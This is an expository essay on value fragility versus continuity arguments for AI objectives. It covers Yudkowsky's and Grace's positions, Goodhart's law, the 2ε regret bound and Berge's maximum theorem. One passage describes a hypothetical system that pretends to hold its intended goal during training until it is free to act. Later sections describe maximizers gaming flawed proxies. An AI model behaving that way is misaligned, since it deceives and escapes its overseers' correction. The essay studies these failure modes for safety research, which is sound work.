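# Does an approximately right objective give an approximately good outcome? Continuity arguments about AI values

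## The claim that nearly right values lead to nearly right outcomes

The continuity argument about advanced AI holds, roughly, that an AI whose values are close to human values will bring about a future nearly as good as the one people would have chosen. The opposing thesis, value fragility, holds that strong optimization of slightly wrong values leads to outcomes of little or no true value. Both sides have in mind an AI capable enough to shape the long-run future, and both accept that nobody is likely to give it exactly the right values, but they disagree about how much worse the remaining error would make the outcome.

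### Yudkowsky's examples and Grace's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, set out the fragility thesis in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He argues for this by removing one part of human value at a time. A mind with nearly all human values except boredom would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that knew which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings ought to be about anything, would enjoy the sense of having made a discovery without discovering anything, and the sense of having helped a friend without helping one. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience would make genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure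 whether such a mind is possible.

He thinks more than one of these omissions would be fatal, but not all of them. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top candidates for qualities whose loss, even one at a time, would destroy most of the expected value of the future.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind need not find endless repetition pointless, because the human appetite for novelty is a quirk of how evolution built people and intelligence alone does not supply it. In his view, most possible goal-pursuing systems would explore only as much as it helped them achieve their goals, then keep using the best option they had found indefinitely. He says that the full defence of the thesis is scattered across years of his other writing. The essay itself contains only the examples, which are good evidence about the loss of a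 whole component of value but weaker evidence about other kinds of error.

Fragility is a separate claim from complexity. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines complexity as the thesis that what people care about can't be summed up in a few simple rules. Fragility is the further thesis that losing even a small part of the rules could give results most people would find unacceptable. The entry compares this to a phone number, where dialling nine digits out of ten correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. But many complex things are not fragile in this way. A photograph of a forest, for example, holds a lot of detail and is still recognisable after a good deal of smudging.

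Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, doubted that the complexity of human values makes them fragile. In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), she observed that the standard examples involve somebody writing down human values and omitting one entirely, and that they also assume an AI that takes over the world quickly and keeps its values forever. She thought a system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many cases would make different and far less ruinous mistakes. Even a written description might come quite close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.

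Grace was even more concerned with the assumption that AI would take over suddenly. If AI's influence grows gradually and people can keep modifying it, the outcome depends on how fast they correct its errors compared with how fast its influence grows. Societies already use law and social pressure to restrain corporations, competitions and political processes whose aims diverge from broad human values. She did not find that record entirely comforting, but saw no obvious reason to expect imperfect AI to be worse.

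Grace (2022) gave a sharper version three years later in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a long list of objections to the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk. She wrote that Yudkowsky's examples show value being lost when one of its components is set to zero. She called this an odd use of "fragile", since it implies little about smaller disturbances. She compared values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but an image model trained on many photographs almost never leaves off the nose. A child drawing from memory makes that kind of mistake, and forgetting boredom is likewise the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory.

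Her argument depends on distinguishing omissions, where the AI's objective gives no weight to something people value, from weight errors, where the objective includes everything people value but weighs some things somewhat too heavily or too lightly against others. She said she could not describe a slight error that would be catastrophic, and asked whether it would be a slightly different concept of justice, or valuing satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy. This is a fair challenge to the other side, although one person's failure to think of an example is modest evidence, and she presented it as such.

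Grace still takes AI risk as a whole seriously. In the Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said she felt most hopeful about the part of the case that concerns whether AI goals will be bad. She also said that her last rough calculation had put the chance of the world's destruction at 19%, and that she would perhaps go higher now.

### The terms of the argument

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The *true objective*, U, scores outcomes by how good they are according to the person or group whose values are at stake. The *proxy*, V, is the utility function that a system optimizes in place of U, whether somebody wrote it by hand or the system learned it. Maximizing a function means choosing the available outcome with the highest score. No physical system does this perfectly, because the calculation is intractable,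 but some come closer than others. The available outcomes make up the *feasible set*, which grows as the system becomes more capable. *Regret* is the true value of the best available outcome minus the true value of the available outcome that maximizes V.

Suppose software plans a person's day off using a proxy for the true objective, learned from records of earlier days. Both the proxy and the true objective range from 0 to 100. The common scale matters because doubling every proxy score would make the proxy look much further from the true objective without changing the software's choices.

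| Outcome | True objective U | Proxy V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hike with friends | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| A museum visit | 80 | 88 | 8 |
| Household chores | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| A favourite film scene, replayed all day | 0 | 95 | 95 |

Suppose the software can arrange only the hike, the museum or the chores. It picks the museum, which has the highest proxy score (88, against 85 for the runner-up), and regret is 90 − 80 = 10. The person gets a slightly worse day than the best one on offer, as the continuity argument predicts. Now suppose the software also gains control of the television, which adds the replayed scene to the feasible set. It picks the scene, and regret jumps to 90 even though the proxy hasn't changed. This is a small instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it.

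The remaining term is *continuous*. A process is continuous if a small enough change in the input gives as small a change in the output as you like. A dimmer knob is continuous, unlike an ordinary light switch. Here the input is the objective that the system pursues, and the output is the true value of what it brings about. If that relation is continuous at the true objective, then for any loss you are willing to accept, some margin of error in the objective keeps the loss below it. Continuity alone does not determine how wide the margin is. A process could be continuous even if an error of one part in a billion ruined half the future. So a proof of continuity would refute the claim that *any* error loses everything, but it would not show whether the errors of real training fall inside the margin.

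### Grace's argument as premises

Grace accepts that the question is quantitative. Laid out in steps, her argument has three premises, each open to different objections.

1. *Training leaves a system with values at some distance d from the ones its trainers intended.* Hardly anyone denies that there is a difference. The trouble is with treating it as a single distance, which presupposes an agreed way of measuring how far apart two objectives are.

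2. *The distance need not be zero, because a small enough d costs little.* Grace's main support is that people differ from one another in their values and nobody regards every such difference as a catastrophe. Two difficulties attack this premise. An omission may look like a small change to a long list of values and still cost nearly everything. And strong optimization may seek out exactly those outcomes where the proxy is wrong, as the day-off software did, so that an error which was harmless under light use becomes expensive.

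3. *For systems that learn from many examples, d is plausibly small, and it shrinks with more data.* The face comparison belongs here. The main objection is that training makes the error small on average over the examples, and an average can hide a large error somewhere else.

If all of this holds, and "small" means the same thing throughout, a well-trained AI produces a future about as good as the intended one.

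Grace names two things that increase d. The first is ordinary error. A function learned from a finite number of examples will not fit the true one exactly, but more data reduces the error. The second is a system that picks up some goal of its own during training, understands its situation, and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to act. Its real values could be almost anything, so it would make no sense to call them "slightly wrong". Grace sets this case aside and argues that d is plausibly very small if developers avoid it. Later, in the Hear This Idea interview, she wondered why pretending would help the system, since training adjusts its weights whether or not the trainers like what it did. She raised this as a puzzle, and it does not rule the case out. The continuity argument therefore covers only systems that do not pretend in this way.

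Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that earlier work has already answered Grace's objections, or that the objections no longer apply if the argument for risk is changed slightly. In one such version, a proxy that is close to the truth everywhere does little harm, and the danger comes from proxies that are nearly perfect in situations people find easy to judge but badly wrong in the ones they don't. In this version, the second premise is true for one meaning of "small", but training does not produce errors that are small in that sense.

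Even if value is fragile, that would not by itself show that good outcomes are unlikely. The research organisation Forethought defends the view that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value, but it warns against concluding from this that good outcomes are unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a heavier-than-air flying machine, yet powered flight is common because designers were aiming for it. A narrow target requires accuracy, and whether training can achieve that accuracy is a separate question.

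### How far apart are two objectives?

The distance between a proxy and the true objective can be measured in more than one way. Suppose that in the day-off software example, 999 of a thousand past days divide evenly among hikes, museums and chores, and on the remaining day the person replayed the film scene. The *average error*, the expected gap between proxy and true objective over those thousand days, is 5.09 points, compared with 5 if that day is left out. The *uniform error*, the largest gap over all available outcomes, rises from 8 to 95 when the scene becomes available. The proxy is therefore close to the true objective on average, even though its uniform error is nearly as large as the scale allows. Knowing that the average error is small is very little help in predicting what a maximizer will do.

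The loss from an error in the objective depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe an outcome, and its value is U = 100 − x² − 100y². The best outcome is x = y = 0, worth 100. A proxy that peaks at x = 1, y = 0 leads to an outcome worth 99, while one that peaks at x = 0, y = 1 misses by the same distance and leads to an outcome worth 0. The loss also depends on whether the limits on the system's choices stop it from moving in the direction of the error.

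Readers of Grace's 2019 post raised a deeper version of the worry. Two descriptions of value that seem close to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, or the reverse, and nobody has written down the measure of similarity that people use. One answer is that machine learning is good at acquiring such measures without anybody writing them down, as it did for vision and speech, where simple hand-written rules had failed. The sceptics replied that a system can predict images well without judging similarity as people do, and that nobody could check whether a system had learned to judge similarity between values that way. This is a strong reason for caution about deploying such a system, but it is a weaker reply to Grace, who was predicting what training will probably produce rather than guaranteeing it.

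A reviewer of the same post proposed treating fragility as a measure of sensitivity. On this view, the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete unless it specifies both a disturbance and the *dynamics*, meaning how the disturbed system goes on to shape the world. Fragility is then how much the worth of the final outcome changes. A system that maximizes a flawed proxy has the same error as one that pursues it more mildly, but different dynamics. The same is true of two versions of the day-off software. A version that suggests plans its owner can refuse wastes a moment of the owner's time, while one that locks the doors and starts the film makes the outcome 90 points worse.

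The outcome depends partly on how far a proxy lies from the true objective, but also on dynamics, which some readers wanted to leave out so that one answer could cover every scenario. Two people can agree about the distance and still disagree about the result, because one pictures a sudden takeover by a maximizer and the other a slow spread of correctable systems. Yudkowsky and Grace differ in this way, and also in the errors they consider. Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value from a mind with lasting control of the future, while Grace's are small trained errors, mostly in a world where people can still correct the system. Each could be right about the case described. The hard case is a small trained error in the objective of a powerful system that nobody can correct any longer. In her 2019 post, Grace grants that imperfect values would be a big problem in that case, but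 doubts that they would wipe out all value.

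## Why an objective that is nearly right everywhere gives a nearly best result

Grace's second premise is that a small enough error in the objective makes the outcome only slightly worse. This is a theorem if "small" refers to the uniform error. Suppose the proxy's score V(x) is within ε of the true value U(x) for every feasible outcome x. Then a system that maximizes V brings about an outcome whose true value is within 2ε of the best available.

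The proof takes three lines. Let b be the best available outcome and c the one the system chooses.

1. U(c) ≥ V(c) − ε, because the proxy overrates c by at most ε.
2. V(c) ≥ V(b), because c has the highest proxy score.
3. V(b) ≥ U(b) − ε, because the proxy underrates b by at most ε.

Together these give U(c) ≥ U(b) − 2ε, so regret is at most 2ε.

The 2 is there because the proxy can be too generous to the chosen outcome and too harsh on the best one at the same time. Suppose two options are truly worth 0.90 and 0.80, and the proxy scores both at 0.85. The largest error is 0.05, the proxy gives no reason to prefer either option, and a system that picks the worse one loses 0.10, which is exactly 2ε. So nobody can replace the 2 with a smaller number unless they assume something more. (If the tie looks like a cheat, score the options 0.849 and 0.851. The largest error is now 0.051 and the system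 definitely picks the worse one.)

The day-off software's regret stays within the bound. When only the hike, the museum and the chores were available, the uniform error was 8, so regret could be at most 16, and it was 10. Adding the replayed film scene raised the uniform error to 95 and the bound to 190, which guarantees nothing because the scale stops at 100.

The three-line argument doesn't depend on what the outcomes are like. U and V can be discontinuous, and the feasible set can be finite or a continuum. Other results, such as Berge's maximum theorem, do require continuity. However, this theorem concerns only the value of the chosen outcome, which may otherwise be nothing like the best one.

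The bound also holds however strongly the system optimizes. A system that searched every available outcome and found the exact maximum of V would still lose no more than 2ε. This is the continuity argument's main strength, because it means strong optimization does no great harm by itself. But a more capable system usually has a larger feasible set, and the error has to stay below ε for the added outcomes too.

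### Imperfect optimizers, gambles and long sequences

Real systems rarely find the exact maximum. If the chosen outcome's proxy score is within δ of the highest, the second line of the proof becomes V(c) ≥ V(b) − δ, and regret is at most 2ε + δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, regret is at most 0.12.

The essay *Bounding Goodhart's Law* reaches this result by splitting regret into three parts:

U(b) − U(c) = [U(b) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(c)] + [V(c) − U(c)]

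The bracketed terms are how much the proxy underrates b, how much b outscores c on the proxy, and how much the proxy overrates c. According to the essay, b does not have to be the best outcome. It could be whatever a competent person would have done, in which case the sum limits how much worse the system can do than that person. This version may be easier to apply, because people can examine and score what a person actually does but may not know what the best outcome is.

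The bound also holds when an action's outcome is uncertain. Each action then has an expected true value and an expected proxy score. If the two functions differ by at most ε on every outcome, these expected values also differ by at most ε, so the same proof works with actions in place of outcomes.

The argument also carries over to decisions made over time, although the formula changes. In reinforcement learning, a system collects a reward at every step and acts to maximize the total. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Suppose the proxy reward is wrong by at most ε at each step. For any fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions), the discounted total is then wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + ⋯ = ε/(1 − γ). Applying the same three lines to policies gives a regret of at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

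With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the system loses at most 2% of that total, the same fraction as in a single choice. The loss can equal the bound. If one policy truly earns 0.51 at every step and another earns 0.49, and the proxy gives both 0.50, the system may choose the second and get a total of 49 instead of 51.

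The argument so far, including the 2% figure, assumes that only the system's objective is wrong and that it correctly predicts what its actions will lead to. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) bounds the error when the system's model of the environment is wrong as well. If the model also misplaces 1% of the probability of what comes next at every step, and the figures above stay the same, the error in a fixed policy's total can rise from 1 to about 50 out of 100. Doubling this to bound regret gives slightly more than 100, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 100 anyway.

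### Small compared with what?

The day-off example used a common scale because the gap between two functions can otherwise look far too large. It can also look far too small. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a nearly flat reward function and its negative can be arbitrarily close, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

Dividing the true values of the three ordinary days off by 10,000 gives 0.009 for the hike, 0.008 for the museum and 0.001 for the chores. If the proxy is the negative of each true value, the largest gap between the two is only 0.018, yet the software picks the chores, the worst option. The theorem still holds, because the loss of 0.008 is less than 2 × 0.018, but it is useless here because no choice could lose more than 0.008.

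ε is meaningful only if the two functions are on a common scale. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) provides one in one of its models by assigning 0 to the worst imaginable outcome and 1 to the best. Even then, ε has to be small relative to the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes the system can bring about. Skalse and colleagues build this into their measure by dividing regret by the range of achievable value.

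The theorem's implications for an AI system depend on the range of outcomes the system can bring about. Suppose the best possible future scores 1, an empty world scores 0, and the present world carried on unchanged scores 0.01. Let ε be 0.01. A system able to bring about the best future would produce one worth at least 0.98. A weaker system, able only to preserve the present world or empty it, could empty it without breaking the bound. On a fixed scale, a given ε is therefore more reassuring for the more powerful system, provided it holds across everything that system can do. Even then, the result could fall short of the best future by 0.02, which is small compared with the value of that future but twice the value of the present world.

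### Which errors do harm

Uniform closeness is sufficient but not necessary for a good result. The system will choose an inferior outcome over the best one only if the amount by which the proxy overrates the inferior outcome, plus the amount by which it underrates the best one, is at least the difference in their true values.

In the day-off example, the proxy underrates the hike by 5 points and overrates the museum by 8. These errors add up to 13, which is more than the true gap of 10 points between them, so the proxy ranks the museum above the hike. The chores are 80 points worse than the hike and the errors add up to only 7, so the proxy still ranks them below it. The replayed film scene is 90 points worse, but the errors add up to 100, so the proxy ranks it above the hike. If the proxy had given the scene 80 points instead of 95, the score would still be absurd for something worth 0,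 and the theorem would guarantee nothing, but the software would choose the museum and lose only 10 points.

Errors in the other direction can be huge and cost nothing. If the proxy had given the chores −1,000, the software would have behaved in exactly the same way. (Skalse and colleagues do construct a distance between reward functions that has to be small for worst-case regret to be low. But their worst case includes swapping one poor policy for another, and a maximizer's final choice never turns on most of those comparisons.)

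This suggests scoring an outcome low when there is little evidence about it. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) analyses systems that follow this rule when learning from a fixed set of past data. If the proxy never overrates anything, the term for overrating c drops out of the sum, and regret is at most U(b) − V(b), the amount by which the proxy underrates the best option.

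*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) gives a simple example of the mistake the rule prevents. A system estimates the average payoff of several actions from past trials and takes the action with the highest estimate. One action is worth nothing, but it has so few trials that its estimate can be very high by luck, and the system then takes it. Scoring each action at the low end of what the data allow would avoid this. But if the best action also has few trials, this cautious score will badly underrate it.

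### Approximation and generalization

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who takes the danger from misaligned AI very seriously, uses the theorem to argue that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". If a proxy is within ε of the true objective everywhere, maximizing it gives a result within 2ε of the best. So whenever maximizing a proxy goes badly wrong, the proxy must have been far off somewhere, typically in circumstances unlike those in which people had found it reliable. A favourite illustration is the story of colonial officials who paid for dead snakes. The number of dead snakes was a decent measure of progress until people started breeding snakes for the payment, and then it was not even roughly right.

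In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth's partner asks why a reward model that is a little off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that such a model would be fine, but that people's ratings are spectacularly far from what they want in many situations. He thinks the word "bias" misleadingly suggests data that are almost correct. He also allows that the proxy need not be nearly right everywhere. Depending on the environment and the optimizer's capability, it can be less accurate, for example, among outcomes that both it and the true objective rate very low.

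The partner accepts the basic point but doubts that the slogan covers every case. At 20, he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day. He drifted towards light, quick books and got very little of what he had wanted from reading. Since light books are common, it seems more natural to say that page count was a poor approximation all along than that a good measure failed in an unusual situation.

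I think the theorem settles part of this and leaves the rest open.

The objective's error on either the chosen outcome or the best one must be at least half the regret, so page count must have overrated the light books or underrated the serious ones by a wide margin. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the large errors to occur in unfamiliar places. Wentworth's slogan adds that claim, which rests on examples like the snake farms.

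### Where the disagreement lies

People who worry about AI risk and people who doubt the usual arguments for it both accept the theorem. Jenner and Treutlein grant it in their reply to Grace, and so does Wentworth. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* draws the optimistic conclusion that strongly optimizing an incorrect utility function is not always bad. The two groups disagree about whether the proxies that training produces will be close to the true objective across the whole feasible set.

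In some settings, people can prove that a condition of this kind holds. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the same three-step proof for a system that picks the rule with the fewest errors on a sample of examples. Here the "outcomes" are the candidate rules, the proxy is a rule's error rate on the sample, and the true objective is its error rate on new cases from the same source. With 1,000 candidates, 2,442 examples are enough to be 99% sure of picking a rule whose error rate is within 0.1 of the best. With a million candidates, 3,823 are enough. This supports the idea that data can make a proxy uniformly reliable. But although the guarantee covers every candidate rule, it applies only to a rule's average error over cases, so the chosen rule may still be badly wrong about a particular case.

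Cross and colleagues show that training which limits how often a proxy disagrees with human values can still permit a catastrophe if it doesn't limit the size of each disagreement. In their example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The AI's values match in the first three cases, but it assigns 1.0 to the crash, so it crashes the trains despite being wrong about only one state in four. They prove that if people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a test that tolerates disagreement on even one state will allow some catastrophic proxy. The proof doesn't establish how often training would produce one. A test that limited every error to 0.05 would have excluded the railway proxy,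 because any proxy that passes it leads to an outcome at most 0.1 worse than the best one, as measured by human values.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski welcomed the precise bounds in *Bounding Goodhart's Law* but thought a uniform bound very unrealistic in many cases. He found it more plausible that the error would be low on average over something like the plans people might think up. He expected it to be very high in a few cases, such as those where the system games the proxy entirely, and a maximizer may well choose those cases.

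## Berge's maximum theorem and how optimal choices respond to a changed objective

The 2ε bound is useful when we know that a proxy is close to the true objective across the whole feasible set. Often we know something less direct, such as that one number in the objective is slightly off. Berge's maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959, gives conditions under which a small change in such a number makes only a small difference to the best achievable value. It also describes how the best choice changes, which the 2ε bound does not. Economists use the theorem to study, for example, how a consumer's purchases respond to prices and income.

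### The theorem and its terms

Suppose a system chooses x, and its objective f(x, θ) also depends on a parameter θ that the system does not choose. The feasible set F(θ) may depend on θ too. Let v(θ) be the highest score any feasible choice achieves, and let S(θ) be the set of feasible choices that achieve it.

Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) state the theorem for ordinary finite-dimensional space in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*. If f is jointly continuous in x and θ, and F is continuous in θ with F(θ) always nonempty and compact, then v is continuous, S is upper hemicontinuous, and S(θ) is always nonempty and compact.

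"Continuous in x and θ together" means the score changes only slightly when x and θ both change slightly. In a space with finitely many dimensions, a set is *compact* if it is bounded and includes its edges. The interval [0, 1], which includes both endpoints, is compact. The numbers strictly below 1 don't form a compact set, and a system told to pick the largest of them has no best choice.

Continuity for a set that depends on θ has two parts. The set is *upper hemicontinuous* at some value of θ if a small enough change in θ adds no members far from the existing ones. It is *lower hemicontinuous* if, after a small enough change, there is still something close to each of the old members. A continuous set has both properties. (Many authors say "semicontinuous" instead.)

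*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) gives two examples of a set that depends on t and has only one of these properties at t = 1. The first set contains only 0 when t is below 1 and is the whole interval [0, 1] when t equals 1. Lowering t slightly from 1 removes every number except 0 but adds none, so the set is upper but not lower hemicontinuous there. The second set is the whole interval when t is below 1 and contains only 0 when t equals 1. Lowering t slightly from 1 keeps 0 but adds numbers as far from it as 1, so this set is lower but not upper hemicontinuous there.

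Berge's theorem requires the feasible set to be both upper and lower hemicontinuous, but it guarantees only upper hemicontinuity for the set of best choices. A small change in θ can therefore eliminate most of the best choices, but any choice that is best after the change will be close to one that was best before.

### Why it holds

Let θ₁, θ₂, … be a sequence of parameters approaching θ. The proof first shows that the best value can't suddenly drop, then that it can't suddenly rise.

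1. Let x be a best choice at θ. Because F is lower hemicontinuous, there are choices x₁, x₂, … that approach x, with each xₖ feasible at θₖ. Their scores f(xₖ, θₖ) approach f(x, θ) = v(θ), and v(θₖ) is at least as high as f(xₖ, θₖ). So in the limit v(θₖ) can't be lower than v(θ).

2. Let yₖ be a best choice at θₖ. One exists because a continuous function on a compact set always reaches a maximum. Since the feasible sets are compact and gain no far-off members, the yₖ can't run off to infinity, and some subsequence of them settles on a choice y that is feasible at θ. Along it, the scores v(θₖ) = f(yₖ, θₖ) approach f(y, θ), which is at most v(θ).

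Together the two steps show that v(θₖ) approaches v(θ). The score f(y, θ) must then equal v(θ), so y is a best choice at θ. Any limit point of the best choices at θₖ is therefore a best choice at θ, which makes S upper hemicontinuous.

### The objective as the parameter

The parameter can be the whole proxy V rather than a number, with the uniform error as the distance between two objectives. Suppose the feasible set is fixed and compact, the true objective U is continuous, and V₁, V₂, … is a sequence of continuous proxies whose uniform error shrinks to zero.

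To apply the theorem, we need the score V(x) to be continuous in the choice and the proxy together. If the choices xₖ approach x, then

|Vₖ(xₖ) − U(x)| ≤ |Vₖ(xₖ) − U(xₖ)| + |U(xₖ) − U(x)|.

The first term on the right is at most the uniform error, and the second shrinks because U is continuous, so the theorem applies. If cₖ maximizes Vₖ and b maximizes U, then the proxy's top score Vₖ(cₖ) approaches U(b). The true value U(cₖ) differs from Vₖ(cₖ) by at most the uniform error, so it also approaches U(b), and regret goes to zero.

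The 2ε bound gives the same conclusion with an explicit rate and under weaker conditions. Berge's theorem adds that the choice itself ends up close to one that is best under the true objective. It is also more useful when people know only that some parameter is nearly right. If the objective is jointly continuous in x and θ, and the feasible set is fixed and compact, then a small enough error in θ guarantees a small uniform error in the objective, but the theorem does not specify how small the error in θ must be.

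### Choices can jump while value does not

Suppose a system chooses a number x between −1 and 1, inclusive, to maximize θx. The best choice is 1 if θ is positive and −1 if θ is negative, and every choice is equally good if θ is zero. The best achievable score is |θ|, which changes continuously with θ.

Suppose the true θ is 0.01 and the proxy's θ is −0.01. The system picks −1 when it should have picked 1, so the true value falls from 0.01 to −0.01. This loss of 0.02 is the largest possible in this decision, but it is small on a scale where other things are worth 1 or 100.

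If a small uniform error in the objective changes the best choice drastically, the old and new choices must have been nearly tied in true value. So a system can behave very differently than its designers would have and still lose almost no true value. Comparing its choices with theirs would exaggerate the loss.

The jump disappears if the objective has a rounded peak. If we replace θx with θx − x²/2, the best choice is x = θ, and the same error moves it only from 0.01 to −0.01. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove a general result for *strongly concave* objectives, which have a single peak and fall away from it at least as fast as some parabola. If the feasible set is also convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and doesn't change too fast with the parameter, the best choice is unique and moves continuously.

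A jump in the optimal choice can seriously harm someone whose interests the objective leaves out. Salas gives an example with a leader, who picks a number x, and a follower, who then picks y between 0 and 1 to maximize xy. The leader's loss is |x| + y. Moving x from −0.01 to 0.01 switches the follower's choice from 0 to 1 and raises the leader's loss from 0.01 to 1.01. The follower's best score rises only from 0 to 0.01, as Berge's theorem requires, but the theorem places no limit on the change in the leader's loss.

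People who rely on a proxy are in the leader's position. Continuity guarantees them a nearly optimal outcome only when the proxy is close to the true objective, because the proxy's score and the true value then nearly coincide. If neither proxy is close to the true objective, two training runs could produce almost identical proxies that lead to outcomes of very different true value.

### A feasible set that keeps growing

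Suppose a system can choose any x from 0 to M. The true objective is U = −x, so each unit of x does one unit of harm and the best choice is x = 0. The proxy is V = −x + θx², with θ = 0.01. Its extra term, θx², is tiny for small x but eventually outweighs the harm as x grows.

| Largest feasible x (M) | Uniform error | Proxy's choice | Proxy's top score | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
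| 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 98.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 102.01 | 101 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The loss is exactly zero until M passes 100, and then it jumps to just over 100. Anybody testing the system with M at 10, 50 and 99 would see perfect behaviour every time. The proxy's top score would give little warning either, since it rises smoothly from zero as M passes 100. (Berge's theorem guarantees this, because the interval from 0 to M changes continuously with M.)

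A more accurate proxy fails at a larger M, but the loss is larger when it does. The jump comes at M = 1/θ, so with θ = 0.001 the system behaves perfectly until M passes 1,000 and then loses about 1,000.

This is consistent with the result about regret, which assumed a fixed feasible set. A θ below 1/M causes no loss, but for any fixed positive θ, a large enough M causes an enormous one. So anyone who uses the theorem to argue that a proxy is accurate enough first needs to specify how much the system will be able to do. If x has no upper limit, the feasible set is no longer compact, the proxy has no maximum, and no positive θ is small enough to prevent a loss.

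A defender of the continuity argument could reasonably reply that matter and energy within reach are finite, so no real feasible set is unbounded. That may well restore compactness. But how accurate the objective must be then depends on the most the system could ever do, which may be far beyond anything its designers have tested.

### A threshold in the true objective

Suppose a town is choosing the height x of a flood wall, between 0 and 1. If x is at least 0.50, the town survives and the outcome is worth 1 − 0.1x, because higher walls cost slightly more. If x is lower, the town floods and the outcome is worth 0. The proxy is the same except that its threshold is 0.49.

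The best wall is 0.50 high and has a true value of 0.95. The proxy is highest for a wall of 0.49, at 0.951. With that wall the town loses everything, and the true value is 0.

The proxy's top score and its choice have barely changed, but U is discontinuous at 0.50, so a choice very close to the best one can be worthless. The uniform error is about 0.95, even though the two objectives differ only for walls between 0.49 and 0.50. The 2ε bound still holds, but it is too large to rule out a worthless choice. Here a small parameter error has produced a large uniform error, which can't happen near the true parameter when the objective is continuous and the feasible set is compact.

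The direction of the error matters a great deal. Optimizing a proxy with the threshold at 0.51 would lead to a wall worth 0.949, a loss of only 0.001. When people know roughly where a threshold lies, they can often protect themselves at little loss by aiming well above it.

Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one, which may be more realistic, makes Berge's theorem apply but doesn't make the proxy any safer at its current accuracy. Suppose the chance of survival rises steadily from 0 at a height of 0.49 to 1 at a height of 0.50. The true objective is now continuous, but if the proxy places this whole rise 0.01 too low, the height that maximizes the proxy is still 0.49, where the town is certain to flood. Keeping the loss to about 0.01 would require placing the rise correctly to within 0.0001.

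### Options that appear or vanish abruptly

The feasible set can also violate the theorem's conditions while the objective stays the same. Riane (2026), in *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu*, describes a buyer who has nothing of value to sell. The buyer can have a good when it is free, but can't afford any of it if the price rises even slightly above zero. The feasible set loses members suddenly, so it isn't lower hemicontinuous, and the best achievable value can drop suddenly too. Regret may still be zero, since it measures the outcome only against available options.

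*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an example in which one player's options depend on what another player does. Two players each pick a number from 0 to 1, and their numbers can't be on opposite sides of 0.5. If the first player picks exactly 0.5, the second can pick any number in the range. If the first picks 0.499, the second can go no higher than 0.5. If the second player wants the highest number possible, this change of 0.001 cuts their best result from 1 to 0.5.

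Options can also appear suddenly. Extra options never lower the true value of the system's choice if it is maximizing the true objective, but they can if it is maximizing a flawed proxy, as when the day-off software gained control of the television. The second of Salas's two sets contains only 0 when t equals 1 and the whole interval when t is any lower. This could describe a system whose restriction fails completely when weakened even slightly. Good behaviour under the full restriction would then be poor evidence about behaviour under a slightly weaker one.

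### Feasible sets without an upper limit

Some unbounded feasible sets are harmless, unlike the one in the growing-set example. *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (Feinberg, 2016) discusses a practical case. A shop with unlimited supply could order any quantity, so its feasible set isn't compact. But costs grow without limit as the order or the stock grows, so enormous orders are never close to optimal. The shop could ignore them without changing its best decision.

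Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld (2013), in *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets*, turn this idea into a theorem. They state it for minimizing costs, but reversing the signs gives a version for maximizing scores. The theorem assumes that the objective is continuous, that the feasible set is lower hemicontinuous, and that, for any compact set of parameters and any score level, the pairs of parameter and feasible choice that reach at least that level form a compact set. Both of Berge's conclusions then hold, even if the feasible sets themselves aren't compact.

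Feinberg and co-authors call this compactness condition *K-inf-compactness*. Feinberg's tutorial illustrates it with the cost |x − a|, where the state x and the action a can each be any number. The pairs with a cost of at most 1 form an endless diagonal strip, but the condition only requires the strip to be bounded over any bounded range of states, as it is here.

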